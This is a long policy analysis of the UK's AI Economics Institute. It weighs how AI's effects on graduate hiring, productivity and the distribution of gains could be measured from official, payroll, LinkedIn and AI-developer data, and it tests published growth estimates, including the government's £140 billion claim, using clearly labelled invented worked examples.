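### Why might graduate vacancies be falling?

Suppose advertised jobs for new graduates fall by a fifth. AI could be the cause, because much graduate work is drafting, coding and summarising. But at least three other things could cause the same fall.

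**Interest rates.** When borrowing is expensive, firms postpone expansion. Young technology companies are especially sensitive because they often depend on investors' money, and they also hire many junior programmers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the Bank of England was already raising rates quickly, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Rates are still an issue, as the Bank raised its main rate again in November 2026, according to its *Bank rate increased to 4%* (2026).

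**Employment taxes.** In April 2025 the government raised employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax, from 13.8% to 15%, and lowered the salary at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000. Before any reliefs, this added £866 (2.9% of pay) to the annual cost of employing a graduate on £30,000 and £1,226 (2.0%) for an experienced employee on £60,000, so junior staff became more expensive relative to senior staff. But the increase was an even larger share of pay for low-paid part-time workers, so the tax does not easily explain why hiring held up better in shops than in software.

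**Weak demand.** A firm with falling sales usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, because dismissals are costly and managers may need the staff later. This hurts graduates looking for a first job more than people who already have jobs.

One way to check for AI's effects on the labour market is to compare occupations that are highly exposed to AI with those that are not. Australia's central bank has built a tool similar to this. *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major, 2026) tracks exposed occupations, young workers and graduates, because changes due to AI may appear in these groups first. This is a good way to notice a change early, but it cannot establish the cause, because exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, and industries that employ many office workers have their own booms and slumps.

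A better comparison stays within one occupation and uses differences between firms. The figures below are invented, and show the change in vacancies for software engineers after some firms adopted AI:

| | Junior vacancies | Senior vacancies | Extra fall for juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI | −30% | −10% | 20 points |
| Firms that did not | −18% | −8% | 10 points |

Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as poor sales or expensive borrowing. That leaves a gap of 20 points at the firms with AI. Some of this gap may be due to things that make juniors less attractive everywhere, such as the tax rise. The 10-point gap at the firms without AI shows how large that part is, and subtracting it leaves 10 points as the estimated effect of AI. In this example, AI would account for a third of the fall in junior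 vacancies at the firms that adopted it.

This estimate could still be wrong in several ways. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do tend to be younger and more productive. A young firm might both buy AI and stop hiring juniors because it is short of cash, so researchers would want to check that the gap between juniors and seniors had changed in the same way at adopting and non-adopting firms for some years before adoption. Firms without AI may also delay hiring because they expect to adopt it soon, which would make the estimate too small. And if AI makes experienced engineers more valuable, senior vacancies will rise at the firms that adopt it, and the gap will overstate the harm to juniors.

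Most of these problems would shrink if firms adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. This would happen if the government allocated support by lottery, and might happen if a software supplier switched on AI features for different customers at different times.

The case for a government body doing the work itself is probably strongest here. The comparison needs data on each firm's AI use and on whom it hires, at what pay and seniority. The ONS has built a new dataset linking employers to their employees, which it thinks could be used to study AI's effects on both. Academics could do the analysis just as well once they had access, but the institute is closer to the departments that hold the records and to the ministers who have to choose between a wage subsidy and a different kind of apprenticeship.

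Even a convincing answer about vacancies would leave much of questions 4 and 5 open. None of the British surveys shows whether AI has raised or lowered the pay of people who use it, or what happens to those who would once have got the missing junior jobs. They may find similar work a few months later or end up in a different career, and researchers would have to follow the same people for years to find out.

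### Who gets the gains?

There is very little direct British evidence on how the gains from AI are divided, partly because there have been few measurable gains. The simplest measure is labour's share of income. Suppose a firm pays 60% of its income to workers. If its income per worker then rises by 10% and pay rises by 3%, labour's share falls to about 56%, even though workers are better off.

Some people think this is already happening. In *AI can fix productivity. But there’s a cost* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Mihir Sharma treats slow private-sector pay growth in Britain as a warning, and argues that policymakers should do more to get young people and those in exposed professions a share of the productivity gains. He may be right about the risk. But pay also grows slowly whenever employers are hiring few people, so the effect of AI on pay is as hard to separate from that of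 weak demand as its effect on vacancies. If AI has contributed little to productivity so far, it is also unlikely to explain much of the gap between productivity and pay.

AI's effect on competition is unclear from the adoption figures. Large firms are more likely to use AI, and Yotzov and colleagues found more use at firms that were already productive, so the leaders could pull further ahead. But among firms that use AI, small ones are more likely to use it extensively, and cheap general tools may let them take on work that used to need a whole department. Researchers would have to follow profits, market shares and closures for several years to find out which effect is stronger.

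They would also have to be careful about adding up gains from individual firms. If a firm uses AI to win customers from a rival, its output per worker may rise while the rival's falls. A study of only the winning firms would find a large benefit from AI even if the industry produced no more than before.

Trade may matter more to Britain than to the United States. The UK government notes in the prospectus that the country is strong in services that AI is likely to affect and is a net importer of AI services and infrastructure. A British law firm that uses an American model could become more productive and win more foreign clients, but part of its gain would go abroad in fees. Britain also pays when the industry's costs go up. Carollo and colleagues found that the boom in data centres had pushed up the price of memory chips, and that software had become more expensive too. British firms are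 mostly buyers of these products, and much of the extra money goes to American suppliers.

Universities can study labour's share and market concentration from national statistics and company accounts, and the institute would add little by repeating that work. It could be more useful on trade, if it can learn what British customers pay foreign AI companies and what they get in return. Official statistics do not yet measure this well. Many firms use free AI tools, which have no market price, so their value is hard to record in GDP. The ONS is working with the institute and others on how to measure AI in the national accounts, and aims to recommend by March 2027 whether separate accounts for AI are feasible and worth having.

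## Where will its data come from?

The institute will depend mostly on data that other organisations collect. When it launched in June 2026, only the partnership with LinkedIn was producing results. The government had not yet worked out what the institute could get from the tax authority and the ONS.

| Source | Most useful for | Main gap | Access in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS surveys | How many firms use AI | Too few replies for fine detail | Published results; access to detailed records still to be explored |
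| Payroll and tax records | Hiring, pay and moves between jobs | No occupations and no information on AI use | Still to be explored |
| LinkedIn | Hiring by occupation and seniority | People who do not keep a profile up to date | Existing partnership |
| Company pledges | How firms reorganise work around AI | Firms choose what to share | Voluntary promise |
| AI developers' records | What people use AI for | Results of the work, and use of rival products | Promise to share "insights" |

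### Official surveys and payroll records

The ONS tracks AI adoption through a survey of businesses, which records what managers know about AI use and very little about individual workers. The main source on workers is the Labour Force Survey, in which the ONS asks households about their jobs and whether they are looking for work. The ONS uses it to calculate Britain's unemployment rate, and it is one of the few sources that record people's age, occupation and education together.

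Fewer than one in five of the households approached for the Labour Force Survey took part in 2023, down from about half ten years earlier. That October, the ONS suspended the survey's figures for several months. The Resolution Foundation estimated in November 2024 that the survey might have missed 930,000 workers. The ONS has since enlarged the sample and has been developing a mostly online replacement.

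Low survey response is a particular problem for research on AI. The ONS gives extra weight to people from groups that rarely reply, such as young men. But suppose graduates who have just started a job are too busy to answer, while unemployed graduates have time. Weighting by age would not correct for this, and the survey would overstate graduate unemployment. If the bias had grown since 2022, it would look a lot like an effect of AI.

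HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, has much better coverage of employees. Employers report every payment on or before payday, along with the employee's date of birth and, for new recruits, the start date. The records cover around 30 million employees, so analysts can study young recruits in a single town. The ONS already publishes monthly employee counts from this data, though the first estimates are unreliable. For May 2025, the ONS first estimated a fall of 109,000 employees, then revised it to 25,000 a month later.

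The biggest omission from payroll records is occupation. HMRC knows what a firm pays a 23-year-old, but not whether that person is a software engineer or a receptionist. The government consulted in 2022 on asking for occupations and decided against it. The records also leave out more than four million self-employed people, including many of the translators, illustrators and copywriters whose work AI can do. Their tax returns can arrive almost ten months after the end of the tax year.

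The ONS partly fills the gap with an annual survey of employers, which samples about 1% of the jobs on their payrolls and records each job's occupation. The survey works well for measuring national pay in a large occupation. But it includes only about two employees from a firm of 200, so researchers cannot use it to follow one firm's junior engineers.

Being part of government does not give the institute automatic access to any of these records. In the launch paper, the government promised only that the institute would work with HMRC and the ONS "to explore what data could be made available". HMRC staff commit a crime if they disclose information about an identifiable taxpayer without legal authority.

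HMRC's analysts could do some of the work and give the institute the totals. *Co-Director Knowledge, Analysis & Intelligence*, an HMRC job advert that closed in August, describes an analysis team of around 700 people that already works with the Treasury and the Office for Budget Responsibility. Alternatively, the institute's researchers could apply to use the HMRC Datalab, a secure facility in Stratford, London, where LSE economists study the taxation of high earners. Using HMRC's analysts would probably be quicker, but the institute's requests would have to compete with HMRC's other priorities.

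### What can LinkedIn add?

LinkedIn data includes occupation and seniority, which payroll records lack. It is also available quickly, so the UK government was able to publish hiring figures for April on 8 June.

LinkedIn counts a hire when a member adds a new employer to their profile, so it misses people who have no profile or rarely update it. Care workers and warehouse staff have less reason to keep a profile than consultants do. The government's analysts put LinkedIn's UK membership at more than 40 million, but only about 34 million people in Britain are in work, so many accounts must belong to students, retired people or people who have stopped using them. The analysts acknowledged that the data were not fully representative, and recommended using them to supplement rather than replace administrative records.

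Even the comparison between junior and senior staff is hard to interpret. In their key messages, the analysts wrote that hiring had fallen at every level of seniority in some of the occupations where AI had become more capable, but later in the same brief they wrote that the weakness in these occupations was "specific to the junior tier". The difference matters a great deal for deciding whether AI is replacing beginners.

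A minister has already overstated what these data show. Kanishka Narayan, then minister for AI, told MPs on 8 July that there was no sign in the UK of net job losses from AI, or of a systematic pattern by age, gender or geography (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said he based that answer on the institute's first publication, done with "private data providers". He may well have been right about the labour market, but if he meant the LinkedIn brief, he needed other evidence, because the brief covers hiring, not job losses, and has no breakdown by gender or region.

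Under a separate agreement, LinkedIn will give Skills England, the government's skills body, anonymised data on jobs, skills, hiring and movement between employers, according to the UK government's *LinkedIn and government join forces to help jobseekers build their careers*. The Department for Work and Pensions will work with LinkedIn to map how people change jobs. If the departments share that map, the institute could use it to study where people go when their occupation shrinks.

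### What did the companies promise?

At the launch, the government mentioned "more than 20 major companies", including BT, Accenture and EDF, but it lists 37 signatories to the data-sharing agreement. Two of them, the British Chambers of Commerce and techUK, are membership bodies.

Signatories promised aggregated data, which "may include" examples of how they use AI, how they support staff and how they redesign their processes. A note at the end weakens the promise by stating that the data will be anonymous, that firms aren't expected to hand over sensitive or proprietary information, and that each firm decides what to provide. Reeves oversold the promise when she told the summit that businesses would share "critical data and insights".

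The institute will probably get useful case studies from these firms. A bank could explain, for example, why it gave AI to its complaints team first and what the team now does with the time saved. But firms have an incentive to share their successes and keep quiet about projects that failed or led to redundancies.

Even complete data from all 37 signatories would be a poor guide to the average British firm. At least ten sell software, cloud computing or AI services, and none is a builder, a restaurant chain or a care provider. The ONS found the lowest use of AI in construction.

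The signatories agreed to meet again after six months, around 8 December 2026, to review progress. Their most useful step then would be to agree a short list of figures that every firm would report in the same way, including the number of junior staff it hired.

### The Joint Statement with AI developers

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft can see what people ask AI to do, which no official survey records. In their Joint Statement with the government, the four companies welcomed the institute and committed to "close collaboration". This would include sharing insights about AI use across the UK economy, partly by building on data and analysis they had already published.

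The government was a little more specific. It promised a working group for the end of June to speed up the institute's research and develop partnerships. It also committed to using its own survey and administrative data for policy research, but did not promise the companies access to that data.

Neither side named a dataset. The companies accepted no deadline and no duty to disclose anything, and the statement has no terms on privacy, publication or what happens if a company withdraws. The companies could meet every commitment in the statement by sending the institute public reports.

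Perhaps the government could get only a loose agreement by June because it had not yet decided what data the institute needed, and it is difficult to negotiate for a dataset before knowing which questions it will be used to answer. The prospectus gave the institute the job of setting out its data requirements, finding the gaps, and "exploring" access to data on how people use AI models.

It is unclear whether the government formed the working group on time, or at all. Eight days after the deadline, Narayan told MPs that the institute was still recruiting. He did not mention the group, but nobody asked him about it. The UK government's job advert *Director, AI Economics Institute (AIEI)*, open until 3 August, gave the future director the task of agreeing an initial research agenda. If the group met in June, the institute did not yet have a permanent director to tell the companies what it wanted.

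### What the developers already publish

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. The researchers used a language model to match each of millions of Claude conversations to a task in O*NET, a US government database that describes the work done in each occupation. O*NET has nearly 20,000 tasks, too many to compare with every conversation, so the model first chose a broad group of tasks and then chose a task within it. The researchers worked with the totals, which protected users' privacy.

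If someone asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet that calculates late-payment charges, the model might classify this as an accounting task, and the conversation would then count towards AI use in accountancy. But the user could be a student, or a plumber doing the books. This method records the kind of work, and the occupation is a guess based on that. The data doesn't show who the user is or whether the spreadsheet worked afterwards.

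OpenAI's researchers used a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). They had models classify about a million messages from consumer accounts, and found that by June 2025 more than 70% had nothing to do with work. They also matched about 130,000 users to records of their occupation and education, inside a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people. This is a promising precedent for the institute, because it shows that a developer can connect AI use to people's jobs without giving researchers anyone's chats.

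In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 200,000 American conversations with the company's Copilot, separating what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. If somebody asks how to repair a printer, the user is repairing equipment and the AI is teaching. In 40% of the conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap at all. A method that records only the topic would not distinguish helping with a job from doing it.

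These studies also show why one company's data give only a partial picture. About 37% of the Claude conversations in Anthropic's first study involved computing and mathematical tasks, while only about 4% of the ChatGPT messages were about programming. The categories are not identical, but the gap is far too large for that to be the only reason. An institute with only Anthropic's data would have thought AI was mainly a tool for programmers. If it had only OpenAI's data, it might have underestimated how much programmers used AI.

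Adding the companies' figures together would not solve this. If ten million people in Britain used one product for work and four million used another, the total could be from ten to fourteen million, depending on how many used both. Much business use also happens through other software, so an AI developer may see that a legal software company sent it a million requests but not which law firms they came from. Counting conversations is also becoming less informative as people give longer jobs to AI agents, since a day's programming and a one-line question can each count as one conversation.

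The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* already cites figures from Anthropic and Microsoft for its claim that the UK ranks among the top 10 to 15 countries for AI use by individuals. The working group could make such comparisons more reliable by getting all four companies to classify British use with the same list of tasks, cover the same month, and report work and private use separately.

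### Connecting AI use to hiring

The UK government also wants the institute to look for "innovative linking" of public and private data, according to the prospectus. For example, researchers could match data on firms' AI use to payroll records, though each step has problems, to see whether firms hire fewer young people after adopting AI.

Researchers first need a list of named firms and the dates when they adopted AI. The data that companies have pledged cannot provide this, because it will be anonymous. AI developers know when a business customer opened its account, but would probably need the customer's permission to share that date. The ONS survey is a better starting point, because a firm that reported no AI use in one round and some in a later one presumably adopted AI in between.

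The researchers then have to find the same firms in the payroll records. One company may run several payrolls, and a group may pay the staff of ten subsidiaries through a single one. It makes sense for the ONS to do the matching, because its business register connects these records and it can build on its new employer–employee dataset.

The Digital Economy Act 2017 allows public bodies to supply records for research in the public interest once they have removed details that identify people. The researchers and the project both need accreditation. In practice, separate staff replace names and National Insurance numbers with codes, the researchers work on a secure system, and somebody checks that their results don't identify anyone before release. A table about a firm's only 24-year-old recruit, for example, would fail that check. Coded records can still count as personal data, so data protection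 law still applies.

Now suppose the matching works and produces these invented figures:

| | Recruits under 25 per 100 staff, year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 firms that adopted AI | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| 2,000 firms that did not | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The number of young recruits per 100 staff fell by one more at firms that adopted AI than at firms that didn't. If the adopting firms employ 200,000 people, that difference amounts to 2,000 fewer young recruits.

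But some managers do not know that their staff use AI. If a fifth of the firms in the second row were using it, with the same effect on hiring, the comparison would understate that effect. The true effect would be 1.25 recruits per 100 staff, or 2,500 people.

Relying on volunteers could do more damage. Suppose that half of the adopting firms cut recruitment of young people by four per 100 staff and the other half made no cuts, which gives the average fall of two in the table. If only half of the firms that made cuts shared their data, but all of those that made none did, the average fall would appear to be 1.33. After subtracting the fall of one at non-adopting firms, the researchers would find an effect of 0.33, a third of the correct figure. This is a good reason to base the study on ONS and HMRC records and use the volunteers' data to help explain the results.

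The lack of data on occupations remains a problem, because recruits under 25 include shop assistants as well as programmers. Private payroll companies could help. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, which include job titles, and combined them with measures of how exposed each occupation was to AI, some from Anthropic's index. This method does not require identifying firms' AI accounts, but it cannot separate employers that use AI from those that do not. Sage, which sells payroll software to British firms, has signed the data-sharing agreement, but the agreement covers AI adoption in signatories' own businesses, not their customers' payrolls. The institute would have to negotiate separately for the payroll data.

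### Could the productivity figures be wrong?

Official statistics can miss some of what AI changes, so even perfect data on who uses AI would not be enough to measure its effect on productivity. In the prospectus, the UK government says the institute should help the ONS measure changes in quality, intangible investment and the output of services.

Statistics can miss an improvement in a product when its price does not change. Suppose a firm charges £1,000 to check a contract, and with AI it finds more of the mistakes for the same fee. If the new service is 10% better, the firm is producing 10% more for its clients, and the price of a given quality has fallen by about 9%. Statisticians who treat the two services as identical will record neither change. Conversely, a company that replaces its helpline with a bad chatbot will appear more productive if statisticians don't adjust for the worse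 service.

Intangible investment is spending on things that last but have no physical form. The national accounts count software and research as investment, but leave out most of what firms spend on training staff and reorganising work. Imagine a firm where 100 people each produce £50,000 a year, a total of £5 million. Five of them then spend a year preparing the firm to use AI, and recorded output falls to £4.75 million. The next year all 100 return to normal work and produce £5.5 million. Official figures would show a fall of 5% followed by a jump of 16%, when the firm had improved by 10% over the two years. This effect could be hiding some of AI's benefits now, and the later recovery could make AI look better than it is.

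Services make up about four fifths of the British economy, and their output is often hard to count. Suppose a lawyer charges £200 an hour, and AI cuts a ten-hour job to five, so the bill falls from £2,000 to £1,000. If statisticians measure the price of legal work by the hourly rate, they will record an unchanged price and half the output. Because hours have also halved, recorded productivity stays the same, even though the lawyer did the same work in half the time. If the lawyer had charged a fixed fee of £2,000, recorded productivity would have doubled.

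The institute can't fix these problems alone, because the ONS is responsible for the statistics. It could still help by finding out how AI is changing the way firms charge. If many law firms move from hourly rates to fixed fees, for example, recorded productivity could rise simply because the statistics start to capture earlier gains.

### What would go on the dashboards?

The government wants the planned dashboards to break the indicators down by region, industry and demographic group. It gave no start date in the prospectus and did not say whether the public would see the dashboards.

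Breaking the results down by both region and industry will be difficult. If about 10,300 firms answer the ONS survey and analysts divide them among 12 regions and nations and 14 industries, the average group has about 61 firms. If 35% of those firms use AI, the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points either way, even before allowing for uneven response. A rise from 35% to 40% in one industry in Wales would be well within that margin, but it could easily look like a trend on a dashboard. The institute should show the margins of error and leave out the smallest groups.

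The indicators also arrive at different speeds. LinkedIn and payroll figures come out within weeks, while the ONS can revise productivity figures for years. Officials will therefore see hiring fall long before they can tell whether the firms involved have become more productive. Payroll data are the best candidate for the main early warning because they cover nearly every employee. Officials could then use LinkedIn data to help choose which occupations to investigate.

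## How can it estimate effects that have not happened yet?

Data on hiring and productivity can only show what AI has already done, but ministers also have to plan for its future effects. The institute's second function, building models and scenarios, is meant to help with this. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing estimates for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and found that predicted gains in total factor productivity over a decade varied widely, from under 1% to 35%. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the measured amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

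In the prospectus, the UK government links the wide range of results to untested assumptions, and gives the institute's modellers four questions. In plainer terms, they are:

1. How might AI's abilities develop, and which existing and new tasks could it take over or help with?
2. How do effects on individual firms and workers add up across the economy, and how much does the answer depend on the modeller's assumptions?
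3. What range of outcomes is plausible for output, productivity, jobs, prices and the public finances?
4. What are Britain's main risks, including its dependence on computing power, energy, skilled people and global supply chains?

### The basic calculation

Many of the estimates start from a multiplication:

**Productivity gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those where using it pays × saving on labour × labour's share of those tasks' costs**

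The estimate weights each task by its share of the economy's costs, so a task that makes up 5% of costs counts five times as much as one that makes up 1%.

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson, set out this method in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. With his inputs slightly rounded, if an economy spends £100 on producing its output, AI could help with tasks costing £20. Within ten years, using it would be profitable for 23% of those, or £4.60. Labour makes up about 54% of that, or £2.48, and AI saves 27% of the labour cost, or 67p. The economy can then produce the same output for £99.33, so productivity rises by about 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

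The 23% figure was always uncertain, because it came from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI from the language models most office workers use. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption and keeping the others the same.

| Assumption changed | From | To | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Share of tasks AI can do | 20% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Share of those where using it pays | 23% | 60% | 1.7% |
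| Saving on labour | 27% | 55% | 1.4% |
| All three | – | – | 8.9% |

These assumptions are plausible. Bellon and colleagues cite studies that put the share of tasks between 23% and 80%, and the productivity gain on each task between 15% and 55%. No single change takes the total above 2%, but all three together make it 13 times as large. Economists who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach very different totals. The last row's estimate is also less reliable, because the method works best for small changes.

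### What do newer estimates change?

The estimate that Reeves quoted in June came from economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues applied an adapted version of Acemoglu's method industry by industry. They multiplied the gain from using AI by the share of tasks exposed to it and the share of firms using it in their core business.

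Some of their assumptions were much higher than Acemoglu's. They took an average gain of 30% from the three most precise experiments and applied it to the whole cost of a task, because a worker who finishes early also frees up a computer and office space. They expected between 30% and about 60% of British firms to use AI heavily by 2034. In the slow case AI spreads like electricity, in the middle one like computers and the internet, and in the fast one like mobile phones.

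For Britain, the estimate from this method was an extra 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. A simple example, using round numbers that are not the OECD's, shows how the method can produce such a range. Suppose AI can help with 35% of tasks and another 25% of firms adopt it. Multiplying these shares by the 30% gain gives 2.6% over ten years, or about 0.26 points a year. With 55% of tasks and another 50% of firms, the result is 8.3%, or about 0.8 points a year.

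Those are gains in total factor productivity. Labour productivity, or output per hour, rises by more because firms invest more when new technology makes investment more profitable. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity, about 1.5 times as much. Applying the same ratio to 0.26 and 0.8 gives labour productivity gains of roughly 0.4 and 1.2.

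Britain ranks near the top of the G7 partly because industries such as finance, law and software make up about 23% of its economy, compared with around 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan. But its starting point is partly a guess, because British adoption figures were not comparable with those of most other G7 countries and the OECD economists had to predict comparable ones from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries.

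Bellon and colleagues kept Acemoglu's saving of 27% but assumed that firms switch to AI for a task when it is cheaper than the worker, given how well AI does the task. To set the overall scale of adoption, they assumed that AI would eventually raise the share of income going to owners of capital by about 10 percentage points, as much as that share rose in Britain during the previous wave of automation, from 1980 to 2014. In their model, total factor productivity is 1.4% higher after ten years and output is 8% higher. Most of the difference comes from investment in the computing and other equipment that firms need to use AI.

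Their 8% figure depends on some generous assumptions. They assumed that the government had already dealt with planning delays, high energy costs and the shortage of finance for growing firms, and that AI would spread twice as fast as the previous wave of automation. They also noted that output would rise less if firms bought much of the extra computing from abroad.

A fuller model lets economists test policies. Bellon and colleagues found that halving the regulatory limits on AI use would add another 1.7 points to output after ten years, and that halving the wage premium for AI specialists, by training or recruiting more of them, would add 1.6. They concluded that doing both could increase the gain from AI by two thirds. The separate effects add up to 63% of the baseline gain after five years but 41% after ten, so the two-thirds figure fits the five-year results better. To reach two thirds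 after ten years, the policies would have to reinforce each other strongly.

### Does Reeves's £140 billion add up?

Reeves told the AI Adoption Summit that the OECD's 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of growth could mean up to £140 billion of extra output by 2035. The growth range does come from the OECD research, but Filippucci and colleagues gave no figure in pounds in their summary of it. In its response to the industry adoption plans, the government equated the same range with £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030, not 2035.

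A rough check needs only the size of the economy. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official fiscal forecaster, reported in its October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) that borrowing of £134 billion in 2025–26 was 4.4% of GDP, which makes GDP about £3.05 trillion. The table shows how much higher annual output would be if the extra growth arrived evenly and people worked the same hours.

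| Extra productivity growth | After five years (2030) | After ten years (2035) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points a year | £61 billion | £124 billion |
| 1.3 points a year | £203 billion | £420 billion |
| Government's figures | £55 billion to £140 billion | Up to £140 billion |

Reeves's two figures are inconsistent. As an annual gain by 2035, £140 billion would be close to the bottom of the OECD range, and the top would be about three times as large. The figure makes no sense as a ten-year total either, because even 0.4 points a year would add up to far more.

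The 2030 version fits better, but not perfectly. The government was measuring gross value added, which leaves out taxes such as VAT and is about a tenth smaller than GDP. On that measure, 0.4 points a year for five years gives £55 billion, which matches the government's lower figure. But the top of the range should then be about £180 billion, not £140 billion. Growth of 1.0 points a year would give £140 billion, and 1.0 is the highest figure in the OECD's middle scenario. Perhaps an official converted that figure into pounds but took the top of the percentage range from the fast scenario, and Reeves's speech then got the date wrong. This is a guess, but the mismatch makes the percentages safer to quote than the pound figures.

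Conversions can also mislead by adding up the gains from several years. The consultancy BCG (2026) estimated that wide use of off-the-shelf AI tools could add 0.3 points a year to productivity growth and around £400 billion to GDP "over a decade". BCG must have added up the gains from all ten years, because an extra 0.3 points a year would make output only about £90 billion higher in the tenth year. Adding them up makes the estimate sound much larger than Reeves's figure.

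### What the multiplication leaves out

In the basic calculation, AI makes existing tasks cheaper and everything else stays much the same. The prospectus lists several things that could change the answer. The most technical is the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines, which measures how far firms switch from one to the other when their relative price changes. An elasticity of 2 means that if AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 2% more AI for each hour of human work.

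A hypothetical translation agency spends £20 on AI for every £80 it spends on translators. The price of AI then halves, while wages stay the same.

| Elasticity | AI used per hour of translators' work | Translators' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 85% |
| 1 | Twice as much | 80% |
| 2 | Four times as much | 67% |

If the elasticity is low, the agency still needs nearly as many translators for each document, and the cheaper AI leaves more of the budget for them. If it is high, the agency replaces many translators with AI. The technology and the price cut are the same in every row. The elasticity probably also changes over time. It should be low while a person has to check every page and higher once customers trust AI translations that nobody has checked, so past data may be a poor guide.

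The translators' jobs also depend on how much more translation customers buy once it is cheaper. If they buy no more, the industry shrinks as a share of the economy, and its further productivity gains matter less to the country.

Acemoglu's multiplication also leaves out new tasks, because it starts from a list of tasks that people already do. For example, the agency might start adapting video games for small markets that nobody could previously afford to serve.

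The multiplication also ignores slow reallocation, which lowers the national gain while displaced workers are looking for jobs.

Faster science could matter more than any of these. In the basic calculation, the gains stop growing once firms have adopted AI, while better research could raise growth every year. The OBR expects underlying total factor productivity growth to reach 0.8% a year in 2030. If AI sped up the flow of useful inventions by a quarter, and growth rose in proportion, that would add 0.2 percentage points a year. After ten years the gain would be 2%, about three times Acemoglu's whole estimate. Bellon and colleagues also thought current estimates could be too low for this reason, though an invention can take many years to reach the market.

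### How does a scenario differ from a forecast?

Unlike a forecast, which is an estimate of what is most likely to happen, a scenario describes what would follow if certain things happened. It can be useful even if those things are fairly unlikely. The *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (Josephs and Miles, 2026) describes the OBR's 50-year scenarios as "not forecasts" but illustrations of the scale of the pressures on the public finances.

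The OBR also has to make a central forecast, because the government's borrowing rules need a single set of numbers. In October it assumed that AI would add 0.2 points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, about a fifth of the 1.1% growth it expects in 2031. It called the scale and timing of this effect highly uncertain.

That is half the low end of the OECD range, but the two estimates cover different periods. The OBR's forecast ends in 2031–32, while the OECD figure is a ten-year average, and new technologies tend to spread slowly at first. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported an earlier OBR analysis in which AI added up to 0.8 points within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of the decade.

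Even a modest error in the productivity forecast would matter to the Treasury. The OBR thinks borrowing could be around £50 billion lower by 2030–31 if productivity growth were half a point higher than forecast, and £40 billion higher if it were half a point lower. The government is on course to meet its main borrowing rule in 2029–30 with only £15 billion to spare.

The institute's scenarios will not change those official numbers unless the OBR chooses to use them. In July 2025 an MP asked the Treasury to request an AI scenario from the OBR. The minister replied that all judgements about AI's effects in the forecasts were for the OBR to make (Reynolds, 2025, *Economic Situation*). The institute could still give the OBR better evidence for those judgements.

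The Bank of England, another of the institute's planned partners, forecasts less far ahead. In the OBR's comparison, the Bank's forecasts stop at 2028, show almost the same growth as the OBR's, and have no separate AI assumption listed. An effect of 0.2 points a year would be hard to see over two years, but the order of events could matter for interest rates. If AI lets firms produce more with the same staff, the economy can grow faster without inflation. If firms first borrow heavily to build data centres, spending rises before the extra output arrives, and the Bank might have to keep rates higher. The OBR notes that some commentators already see competition for finance from AI investment as one reason for higher government borrowing costs around the world.

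In the prospectus, the UK government asks for scenarios with different kinds of adjustment as well as different speeds of adoption. The same productivity gain can affect output and the public finances differently, depending on whether displaced workers find new jobs. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 5% over five years. If displaced workers quickly find new jobs and total hours do not change, annual output rises by about £150 billion. If hours fall by 3% because people cannot find work, it rises by only £56 billion, and the government also has to pay more in benefits. The OBR estimated in March that unemployment peaking at around 7% would add an average of £20 billion a year to borrowing.

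Scenarios also suit the fourth question, on Britain's dependence on others. Bellon and colleagues modelled a future in which foreign AI becomes much more expensive for British firms, with and without a domestic alternative that is 90% as effective. They found that even moderate disruption could cause large losses, and that domestic capacity could be worth far more as insurance than the £2 billion or so the government has committed to AI. That conclusion depends on British developers getting that close to the best models. Bellon and colleagues call 90% conservative, but also cite an index on which DeepSeek, a Chinese model, scored only about 74% as high as the leaders.

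Scenarios carry the risk that ministers can pick the one they like. Reeves gave the whole range for growth but only the "up to" figure for output. The institute could make selective use harder by publishing a few scenarios together, with the assumptions behind each and the signs that it was coming true.

### How quickly do the assumptions go out of date?

The assumptions about what AI can do go out of date fastest. Filippucci and colleagues published in 2025, but their exposure figures refer to the language models of 2023. Even their "expanded capabilities" case only adds better software to those models. Later AI could therefore have a larger effect than 1.3 points, the top of the range. The experiments behind the 27% and 30% savings are also mostly from 2023.

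In its January review, the UK government reported that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own had been doubling about every seven months in coding, cyber security and research. At that pace, length grows about 35-fold in three years, so agents that could complete ten-minute tasks at the end of 2023 would be succeeded by agents that could complete tasks of almost six hours at the end of 2026. By December 2026, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

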